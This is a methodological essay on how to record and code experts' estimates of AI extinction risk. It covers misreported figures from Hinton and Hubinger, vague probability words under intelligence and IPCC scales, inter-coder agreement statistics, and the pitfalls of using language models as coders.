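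Hinton presents the opposite problem because he has given so many figures. In December 2024, The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) presented his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades as a change of view. The estimate was higher than the 10 percent over 20 years that TechRadar had reported, but he had already given 10 to 20 percent that June. TechSpot later quoted him giving the same range for the chance that AI systems "will take over", which need not kill anyone, and calling it "just a wild guess". In August 2026 he repeated the range on CNN and said that people who give such numbers are reporting their "gut feeling". An entry reading "Hinton, 10–20%, extinction" omits the dates, the time frames, his use of the same range for takeover, and his caveats.

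The meaning of an estimate can depend on the question that prompted it. Lina Khan's 15 percent appears on several lists. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist and gave the figure only after the interviewer asked whether she meant zero. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said "like 20 percent" when an interviewer asked for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100. That is a different event from extinction, since AI could kill her without killing most other people.

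### The Hubinger statement

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the estimate of more than 10 percent mentioned earlier. He was replying on 8 September 2026 to Jacob Coxon, the colleague whose resignation post had gone viral. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* prints almost all of Hubinger's reply, in which he also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence created by AI systems that improve themselves.

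In her article criticising p(doom), Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly but a few lines later describes it as the chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". A decade from September 2026 ends in September 2036, so even if "by 2030" means the end of that year, she has cut the period by more than half. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over the ten years. She may have read "the next decade" as "this decade", or confused Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's.

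This looks like a careless paraphrase, not quote-mining. Shendruk printed the original sentence and linked to it, and the earlier deadline doesn't strengthen her argument that such numbers aren't based on data. But a compiler who copied only her paraphrase would record the wrong forecast.

Other news reports changed other parts of the statement. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) kept the lower bound, the outcome and the period in the headline. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "within the decade" beneath the headline. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10 percent" to 10 percent and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. If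 his figure assumed that safeguards fail, his overall estimate would be lower.

Briefly's *Shut It Down* merged the two men and presented Hubinger as a former employee. This matters because readers may judge a warning differently if the speaker still works for the company. Hubinger also wrote "we" about the possibility that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" about the probability, so it would be wrong to attribute his estimate of more than 10 percent to Anthropic or its researchers.

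The reports differ even on the date. Fox LA puts Coxon's thread on Sunday, while Maxwell says he resigned on Tuesday. According to X's post IDs, which encode the time of posting, Coxon's and Hubinger's posts went up about 80 minutes apart on Tuesday, US time.

### Signed statements

The 2023 statement on extinction risk was kept to one sentence to attract broad agreement. People can have more reasons for signing a shorter text. Buterin, whose p(doom) is 12 percent, signed it, and so did Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation that published it and whose p(doom) is above 80 percent. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then explained on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, but that he thought the risk should be taken seriously, like pandemics and nuclear war.

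Coders should not count signatories of the 2023 statement as people who expect extinction, or assign them a minimum probability. *If Anyone Builds It* comes close to this mistake. Everyone quoted in its main list signed the statement, and the page presents the numbers as "experts throughout the field" reporting an emergency. But a list of only signatories can't show what the rest of the field thinks.

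A missing signature is even harder to interpret. The person may have disagreed with the letter, wanted a stronger one, worried about an employer's reaction or never heard of it. Researchers know how many people were invited to take a survey, even one with a 15 percent response rate, but they usually don't know how many had the chance to sign an open letter.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, ask for tools to control the pace of development, but they don't ask for a pause or mention extinction. A fair summary is that more than a thousand AI insiders want the option to slow down, not that they call for a pause.

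Only 76 of the signatories added comments, and a keyword search could easily misclassify them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, said a US-supported effort was existential for "the liberties of the free world". A search for "existential" would find Ryan's comment but miss Gao's, which is the one about survival. The commenters wrote in a personal capacity, so their remarks aren't evidence of what their employers or the other signatories believe.

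A dataset should record a signature as a separate kind of entry, with the exact text of the signed statement and no probability. If a signatory has given a probability elsewhere, it should go in its own dated entry.

### What to record

Most of the errors above would be easy to spot if each entry included enough of the original text. The table shows a suitable format, using Hubinger's post as an example.

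| Field | What to enter | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim text | The key sentence and at least two sentences on either side | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", with the rest of the post |
| Source | The original and a saved copy, plus the place where the compiler found it | Post on X; nearly complete text at Fox LA |
| Date | When the person said it, not when someone reported it | 8 September 2026 |
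| Question asked | The exact question, including any number the interviewer suggested | None; he was replying to Coxon's thread |
| Definition | Outcome, cause, period and conditions, with "not stated" where necessary | All humans die; AI, with superintelligence as the main worry; to September 2036; no condition stated |
| Later revisions | Every later figure or clarification, with its date | Leave open and check again before publication |
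| Financial interest | Employer, shares, funding, or a book or campaign to promote | Anthropic employee; company about to go public; shareholding not stated |

The surrounding sentences matter most, because they let another reader check the other fields. If the original is a video, the compiler should note the timestamp where the answer begins and transcribe the question too. The verbatim field should also preserve symbols such as ">", since "more than 10 percent" could mean 11 percent or 60 percent.

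Revisions need their own dates because people change their minds. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his figure was above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. Keeping only the latest figure would hide the change, and treating the two as separate people's opinions would count him twice. Careless copying can also introduce small differences. Sources put AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's figure anywhere from 99.9 to 99.999999 percent. Although these look almost the same, the first implies a chance of survival 100,000 times larger than the second.

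Financial interests are worth recording for everyone, including sceptics and campaigners. Axios noted that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The same interest could lead an employee to play up the danger or to keep quiet about it. LeCun worked for a company that builds AI and later founded another, and If Anyone Builds It is sold commercially. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, but recording them lets an analyst check whether the overall picture changes when people with a particular interest are left out.

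### A search rule that also finds dissent

A search for "p(doom)" will mostly find people who use the term. A fairer search starts with a list of names and uses the same procedure for each.

1. Before reading any statements, choose a list of people that someone else compiled for another purpose, such as the invited speakers at the main machine-learning conferences over three years.
2. Search for every name together with the same terms. Include neutral ones ("existential risk", "extinction", "catastrophe") and ones that sceptics favour ("hype", "overblown", "science fiction").
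3. Spend the same amount of time on each person and cover the same dates.
4. Record every relevant statement, whether or not it contains a number. Mark each person as having given a number, an opinion in words, a refusal to estimate, or no statement that the search could find.
5. Publish the list of names, the search terms and the number of people in each group.

If a compiler looks up 100 experts and records 25 numbers, 30 opinions in words, 5 refusals and 40 blanks, the headline can't be "experts say 20 percent", even if 20 percent is the median of the 25 numbers. The compiler also can't count a blank as a zero, because people may keep quiet about a risk they take seriously. The compiler can send the people with blanks the same question, as the organiser of the 2011 interviews did, and ask everyone with an entry to check it. Christiano's breakdown of his podcast figures suggests that at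 least some experts are willing to correct the record.

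## Interpreting probability words and loose numbers

Many experts describe the risk from AI only in words, saying that a catastrophe "could" happen, that it is "plausible" or "unlikely", or that there is "a real risk" of one. People use the same word for very different probabilities, even when they have jointly approved the sentence containing it. An analyst who records every "unlikely" as 20 percent, to compare it with other experts' percentages, may therefore misstate what some experts meant.

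In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a co-founder of the office, what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

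### How readers interpret the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent such confusion by defining its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow the definitions. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

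| Term | IPCC definition | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no probability range, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Half of the sentences with these terms contained a second negative ("very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue"). This may have confused readers, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Printing the range beside the word reduced the share of answers outside the official definition from 53 to 41 percent. Access to the table of definitions helped less.

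*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's statements to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. If people read AI experts in the same way, a reader who turns "very unlikely" into a number will tend to choose a higher probability than the expert meant.

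AI experts rarely define their terms. In 2026 Adam Kucharski published the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people, mostly in the UK and the US, gave a percentage for each of 19 probability phrases. Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*.

| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
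| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |

The participants volunteered and saw the phrases without context, which also affects how people read them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people took the same word to mean a higher probability when the event was more common or its consequences were more severe. Human extinction would be extremely severe but has never happened, so its severity would raise the probability people read into a word and its rarity would lower it. The quiz can't show which effect is stronger.

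Specialists also disagree about words in their own field. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, including one who put it at 8 slopes in 100. This is possibly because a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to someone deciding whether to cross the slope. AI researchers could easily think about extinction the same way.

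Numbers reduce this kind of misunderstanding. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 patients taking statins estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2 percent on average when they read that it was "common", and at 8.1 percent when they read the numerical equivalent.

### Possibility, probability and importance

A speaker who says "There is a real risk that AI will escape human control" may mean that an escape is merely possible, that it is fairly probable, or that it deserves attention whatever its probability. Only the second meaning is an estimate of how likely an escape is.

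Geoffrey Hinton kept to the first kind of claim in a CBS interview in March 2023. The interviewer asked about the chances of AI wiping out humanity and whether they could put a number on it. Hinton laughed and said "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", then added that it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduces the exchange because news articles often left out the context. Coding "not inconceivable" as a percentage would attribute to Hinton a number he declined to give.

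Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when something is neither certain nor impossible and the evidence doesn't support any odds. He treated "could", "may", "might" and "conceivable" as synonyms, and banned adjectives like "serious" because they hint at odds without stating them. But he admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" also means a low probability, perhaps anything below 20, 30 or 40 percent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a synthesis of 20 studies that found broad agreement about most of 52 expressions, with "possible" as the notable exception. Kucharski's respondents gave "could happen" a median of 40 percent, so coders who used the typical reader's interpretation would record an expert who merely refuses to rule out extinction as thinking it almost as likely as not.

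"Plausible" has a similar problem because it often describes an explanation. An expert may call a takeover scenario plausible because she can see how each step would lead to the next, but still think the whole sequence will probably never happen.

Statements about how important a risk is can be mistaken for statements about how probable it is, and vice versa. Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk without believing that AI posed one, so his signature shows concern but not a high probability. Kent noticed that a 30 percent chance of an important event is highly significant, but an analyst who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends. A compiler who files everyone who says "unlikely" under "sceptics" may therefore include people who want governments to act immediately.

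The surrounding sentences often show which claim the speaker is making. Someone responding to the objection "that's science fiction" is probably arguing that a catastrophe is possible, whereas someone comparing catastrophe with other outcomes is more likely to be talking about its probability.

### Loose numbers

A percentage can also be vaguer than it looks. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that more than half of the estimates in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. An expert who says 10 percent may only have been choosing between 5, 10 and 20, so another expert's answer of 12 percent isn't good evidence that they disagree. "Fifty percent" can mean that the speaker has weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or has no idea. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes a signatory of the 2023 statement who gave 50 percent over "an undefined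 time period" and called the outcome a coin toss.

Ranges are ambiguous too, because they can describe the speaker's own estimate or the views the speaker finds reasonable, as Holden Karnofsky's 10 to 90 percent does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave both kinds of figure in one sentence. He put his own estimate of doom at 70 percent and said that people who put it below about 20 percent were being very unreasonable.

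Replacing a range with its midpoint adds an assumption about scale. Shane Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" has a midpoint of 27.5 percent on an ordinary scale but about 16 percent on a logarithmic one, and he gave no reason to prefer either.

"Non-zero" contains even less information. It is literally true of both a one-in-a-billion chance and a 99 percent chance, so it belongs in the same category as "possible". A comparison sets a limit on the probability, but that limit is often unknown. If someone says that AI is less likely than an asteroid to destroy humanity, the analyst needs to know what probability the speaker gives to the asteroid and over what period.

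#### Hinton's two estimates

Some estimates already take other people's opinions into account. Hinton's personal estimate is more than 50 percent, which he adjusts to 10 to 20 percent after considering what others think. Both are legitimate. The personal estimate shows where his own reasoning leads. The adjusted one is probably more useful to an official who can consult only Hinton, because it allows for disagreement from other well-informed people. However, the adjusted estimate also depends on whom he knows, and they aren't a random sample of experts.

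Adjusted figures can mislead an analyst who combines them. Suppose the five researchers from the earlier example, who gave 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent, compare answers and each moves halfway towards the group's mean of 15.6 percent. Their answers become 8.3, 8.8, 10.3, 12.8 and 37.8 percent. The mean is unchanged, but the median has roughly doubled and the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If only the most worried researcher adjusts, the mean falls to 11.2 percent. An interviewer can avoid this problem by asking for each expert's estimate before and after adjustment and recording the two separately.

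### One sentence under three scales

Suppose an expert says, "It's unlikely that AI will cause human extinction this century." Three official scales assign numbers to "unlikely". ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets the scale for US intelligence agencies, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British one, and the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* contains the one for climate science.

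| Scale | "Unlikely" | Midpoint | "Very unlikely" | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 20–45% | 32.5% | 5–20% | 1–5% |
| UK government | 25–35% | 30% | 10–20% ("highly unlikely") | Above 0 to 5% |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 16.5% | 0–10% | 0–1% |

Under the US scale, an expert who calls extinction "unlikely" gives it at least a 20 percent chance, four times the median among AI researchers, even though she may have meant to reassure people. Under the IPCC's scale, she could mean anything from zero to 33 percent. The three ranges overlap between 25 and 33 percent, but the overlap isn't necessarily a good estimate, because it excludes 5 percent, which many people would call unlikely.

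The scales are also too coarse for much of the dispute about extinction. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is below the bottom of the US scale. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers both 5 percent and the 1 in 30 million that the public gave when answering in the "1 in X" format.

A scale based on how people actually use probability words would help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used American survey answers to set new boundaries for the IPCC's terms, then checked the old and new boundaries against answers from Britain and Australia. Only about a quarter of readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, even though the readers could consult its table. For the new ranges, the figure was 40 to 50 percent.

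### A rule for recording vague statements

A defensible procedure keeps the original statement and makes any conversion visible.

1. Keep the speaker's exact words, with their context.
2. If the statement is only about possibility or importance, leave the probability blank.
3. If it is about probability, record an interval and name the scale it comes from. Don't replace the interval with its midpoint.
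4. Run the analysis with all these entries at the low ends of their intervals and again with all of them at the high ends, then repeat it under another scale. Report a conclusion as firm only if it holds every time.

Suppose a compiler has statements about extinction from 20 experts. Seven gave figures of at least 5 percent, five gave lower figures, and eight said "unlikely". Under the US and British scales, all eight count as at least 5 percent, which brings the total to 15. At the low end of the IPCC's range, none do, and the total stays at seven. The compiler can therefore report that at least a third of these experts put the risk at 5 percent or more, but not that most do, because only the first claim holds under both readings.

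The interval assigned to a probability word is the analyst's assumption unless the speaker has adopted the scale. Using a language model for the conversion doesn't remove that assumption. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models translated probability words much as people do, but the models' own beliefs about the statement distorted the result far more than people's did. When a model converts a remark about AI catastrophe into a number, that number may partly reflect the model's own opinion.

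#### The objection about false precision

Many organisations deliberately avoid numbers. The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55 percent might look too precise. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that other organisations want to avoid an "illusion of rigor". One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

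The objection is a good one against single figures, because an analyst who records an expert's "unlikely" as 30 percent has added information that the expert never gave. It is much weaker against intervals, because readers notice how wide they are. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrow ranges beside "likely", readers considered a range of probabilities 19 percentage points wide to be consistent with the word, compared with 32 points when the printed ranges were wide. If the analyst leaves the word alone, each reader may still silently supply a different number, as the State Department official did.

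Some speakers have no odds in mind, and if pressed for a number, they may give one that means very little. Kent complained that when intelligence analysts said something was impossible to estimate, officials asked what they were being paid for. Interviewers can put AI experts under similar pressure. Kent favoured numerical odds, but he still wanted analysts to write "possible" and stop there when they could honestly say nothing more. A dataset of expert opinion needs to allow the same answer.

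## Coding statements into categories

Many public remarks about AI catastrophe contain no number, so anyone who wants to report how many experts are worried has to sort them into groups such as "concerned" and "not concerned". Coding means assigning statements to categories or numbers by written rules, collected in a codebook. Careful readers can still sort the same remarks differently. Even when they agree, an analyst can reach opposite headline findings from the same codes by merging some categories or leaving one out.

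### Writing and testing a codebook

The analyst first chooses the unit to code, which can be a person, a document or a sentence. Geoffrey Hinton has discussed extinction in many interviews, so in a count of sentences he could outweigh twenty colleagues who each spoke once. To report how many experts are worried, the analyst needs to code by person and have a rule for people who change their minds, such as using each person's latest statement before a fixed date.

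Each category needs an inclusion rule and an example. A single choice between "concerned" and "not concerned" works badly for someone like Bruce Schneier, who signed the 2023 statement without believing that AI posed a risk of extinction. One coder might call him concerned because he signed, and another might call him unconcerned because of his explanation. Asking separately whether someone signed the statement and whether they said AI poses a risk of extinction avoids this disagreement.

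| Question | Code | Inclusion rule | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause human extinction? | Yes | Accepts that it could happen, however unlikely | "I can't rule out that it kills us all" |
| | No | Denies that it could happen | "Software can't wipe out a species" |
| | Not stated | Talks only about other harms, or about none | "Deepfakes will ruin elections" |
| Should people act on this risk now? | Yes | Asks for research, rules or restraint because of it | "Governments should prepare for the worst" |
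| | No | Calls attention to it premature or harmful | "This distracts us from discrimination" |
| | Not stated | Gives no view on what to do | "Extinction is possible" |

Schneier's answers are "no" and "yes". The "not stated" codes matter because without them coders have to guess.

A pilot on perhaps 20 statements shows which rules people misread. Once the rules have been revised, two people code every statement without seeing each other's codes or the speaker's name. A coder who knows that a hedged remark came from Yann LeCun may read it as more dismissive than it is. The analyst measures agreement before the coders discuss their differences, because the usual statistics are valid only if the coders worked independently.

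Discussion can still improve the codes. Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, had five people code 21 conservation papers on 23 variables. Average agreement with the lead author rose from 45 percent before discussion to 88 percent after it. Most of the disagreements were slips, such as overlooking a passage or entering the wrong code number. Others came from vague categories, as when different raters classified mangroves as a species, as trees and as an ecosystem. The team told the other raters that they didn't have to agree, but some of the improvement may have been deference, because the lead author ran the discussions and the other raters were paid students.

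A third coder can decide the remaining cases. The analyst should then publish the statements, the codebook, both coders' original codes and the final codes, so that a critic who would define a category differently can recode the data.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-coder agreement is how far independent coders give the same statement the same code, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two people who call nearly everyone "concerned" will agree most of the time even if they barely read the statements. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, is

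κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two people code 100 statements as follows.

| | Second coder: concerned | Second coder: not concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: concerned** | 70 | 10 |
| **First coder: not concerned** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 statements. Each coder uses "concerned" 80 percent of the time, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of statements, and both choose "not concerned" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 68 percent, and

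κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

If the coders had instead agreed on 40 "concerned" and 40 "not concerned" statements, observed agreement would still be 80 percent, but chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.6.

The low kappa reflects a real problem with the rarer category. The coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 statements that at least one of them called "not concerned". The overall percentage happens to be unaffected, since each coder would report that 20 percent of the statements show no concern. But a list of named sceptics would be unreliable, and a comparison between company employees and academics might be too. It's best to publish the whole table beside kappa, because readers can't tell from kappa alone which category caused the problem.

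Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders, when some coders skipped statements, or when the codes are ordered or numerical. On a scale from "very concerned" to "not concerned", it can count a disagreement between neighbouring codes as smaller than one between the two ends. Weighted kappa can do this too, but only for two coders.

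Beher and colleagues cite recommended minimums of 0.6 for kappa and 0.8 for alpha, and note that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The example falls below both. But meeting them wouldn't show that the codes are correct. If the coding rule were to record everyone who signed the 2023 statement as expecting extinction, two coders could reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong about Schneier.

### Etzioni's poll and the 25-year category

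Merging categories can make answers to one question look like answers to another. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked only when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Nick Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None said within 10 years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never.

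Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so BioEdge reported that 92 percent of the fellows put superintelligence there. That figure combines people who expected it in 2042 with people who thought it impossible. The subtitle of Etzioni's article went further, stating that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. The reporter Mike Brown wrote that the survey "suggests we have little to worry about".

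Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had no question about a threat. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's reading counted him as unworried, although he is a prominent advocate of work on AI risk. They pointed out that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also argued that a danger more than 25 years away should not be ignored, since the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

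Their objection refutes the subtitle, but their counter-evidence also merges categories. They cite a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure doesn't show how many respondents feared an existential catastrophe, because an effect can be bad on balance without being existential.

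In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about risk should rest on data and that his article had offered unique data, but he didn't defend drawing conclusions about danger from predicted dates. He could have argued that distant risks deserve less attention today, but that would have been his own judgment about priorities, not a finding about the fellows.

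### The 97 percent and the papers that took no position

The best-known dispute over coding expert opinion comes from climate science. For *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013), volunteers coded 11,944 abstracts on a seven-point scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection of human-caused warming. The famous figure of 97 percent endorsement excludes the two-thirds of abstracts that took no position. The same codes give several other percentages, depending on which abstracts are counted.

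| Abstracts counted | Endorse | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,896 | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Those expressing a position, including uncertainty | 3,896 | 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Explicit endorsements and rejections | 986 | 1,010 | 97.6% |
| Explicit, and stating whether humans cause more or less than half | 64 | 73 | 88% |

A co-author of the study gave a figure of 96 percent for papers that quantify the human influence, in a reply on Brigitte Nerlich's blog (2013). That figure presumably comes from a separate exercise in which scientists rated their own papers.

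Cook's team left out the neutral abstracts because researchers rarely restate what their field regards as settled. About 1,200 scientists rated their own full papers, and their ratings support this reasoning, since 55 percent of the papers with neutral abstracts turned out to endorse human-caused warming. Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2 percent endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14 percent of the invited scientists replied, but asking people whether a coder understood them correctly is still one of the best checks.

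Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, made several criticisms of the coding:

- The raters weren't independent. Cook recruited them through his website, Skeptical Science, and he and his co-authors rated abstracts themselves.
- Many of the endorsements came from papers on the impacts of warming or on policy. An economist who writes about carbon taxes, Tol argued, provides no evidence about what causes warming. Among papers on methods and past climates, the consensus was about 93 percent.
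- The abstract ratings matched the scientists' ratings of their own papers poorly, with a kappa of only 0.10.
- Correcting for the errors that probably remained would lower the consensus to 91 percent.
- Cook withheld the raters' identities and the times of their ratings, so nobody could test whether some raters differed systematically from the rest.

Tol nevertheless had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. He was disputing whether this study had demonstrated it.

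Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, showed that the 91 percent figure came from Tol's mistaken assumption that coding errors followed the same pattern in every category. That assumption moved 293 abstracts from "no position" to "rejection", although the raters had found only 78 rejections in total. When raters disagreed about a neutral abstract, it ended up as a rejection only 1.8 percent of the time. With the observed pattern of errors, the consensus stayed within 0.2 points of 97.1 percent. The team attributed the low kappa to the volunteers having read only abstracts while the scientists rated whole papers, and said that releasing more data would compromise the raters' anonymity.

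Cook's team is right about the 97 percent, but Tol's complaint about the raters is partly justified. The raters initially disagreed on 33 percent of the endorsement codes, and Cook's team published no kappa. Using the final distribution of codes as a rough guide to chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.33. Many of the disagreements didn't matter to the 97 percent figure, because moving an abstract from explicit to implicit endorsement doesn't change it. Still, the raters shared an outlook, and Tol repeated in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) that the study lacked tests for differences between them. A new project could avoid the dispute over secrecy by getting coders' consent in advance to publish their codes under random ID numbers.

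It would be a mistake to code AI papers with the method that produced the 97 percent figure for climate consensus, which leaves out papers that state no position. If 45 of 1,000 machine-learning papers expressed concern about extinction, 5 dismissed it and 950 never mentioned it, this method would give a figure of 90 percent concerned, when only 4.5 percent of the papers expressed concern. Climate researchers had evidence that silence often meant agreement, but nobody has similar evidence for AI. An author who doesn't mention extinction may be worried about it, may dismiss it or may simply be writing about another topic.

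### Counting what people say in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of 25 researchers "identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks". The researchers came from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and were interviewed in August and September 2025. The worry is that AI systems able to do AI research could build better successors, which would build better ones still, faster than people could follow.

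The whole interview was about automated AI research, so "identified" wrongly suggests that the researchers could have named any risk. After several questions on how it would happen, the interviewer asked whether it posed or amplified any risks, and then how worried the person was about it "compared to other AI risks". That comparison makes the count more informative than a count of people who merely agreed there was some risk. But a person who has just spent half an hour on one danger is likely to rank it higher than someone who answers the UCL-led survey's open question about their greatest worry.

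The selection of participants probably also raised the count. The team invited 182 people, some of whom it found by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others at workshops on topics like self-improving models or through personal contacts and referrals. People who work on automated AI research are more likely to think it important, although the team also looked for critics.

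The paper doesn't give the rule for counting someone among the 20. It reports that one researcher developed the codes alone, so the team calculated no inter-coder agreement. It also reports that the AI model Claude sorted participants into the categories shown in the charts. Without a rule or a second coder, readers can't tell whether "severe and urgent" required both words, or whether someone who called the risk serious but distant would count.

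Other figures in the paper show how much such choices matter. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the results section, 10 of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal. Adding the six who gave mixed answers brings the total to only 16. The abstract also lists concentration of power among the most frequently raised concerns, but that theme occurred in six transcripts, compared with 18 for the idea that automated research amplifies every other AI risk and 17 for the fear that society will adapt too slowly.

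Even an accurate count of themes is easy to misread, because some topics never come up in a conversation that follows each person's interests. Six mentions of power concentration don't mean that the other 19 people are unconcerned about it. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claims about a consensus. They wanted to understand why researchers expect different outcomes, and the interviews serve that purpose well. The 20 out of 25 figure is best reported with its prompt, as in "20 of the 25 people who agreed to discuss automated AI research ranked it among the most serious AI risks when asked to compare."

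### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of statements cheaply, but small errors in the codes can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even with the best models, the statistical conclusion differed from the one based on human codes in about 31 percent of cases. The error rate was as low as 5 percent for detecting humour but exceeded 65 percent for some tasks that classified ideology or the framing of an issue, which are more similar to coding opinions about AI.

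Those models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind the current ones. The measure is also strict, since a result that moves from just below the threshold for statistical significance to just above it counts as an error. The finding about deliberate misuse is harder to discount. When the human codes showed no difference between two groups, a researcher who could choose among the tested models and prompts could produce a statistically significant difference 94 percent of the time. Analysts should therefore fix the model and the prompt before they see any results.

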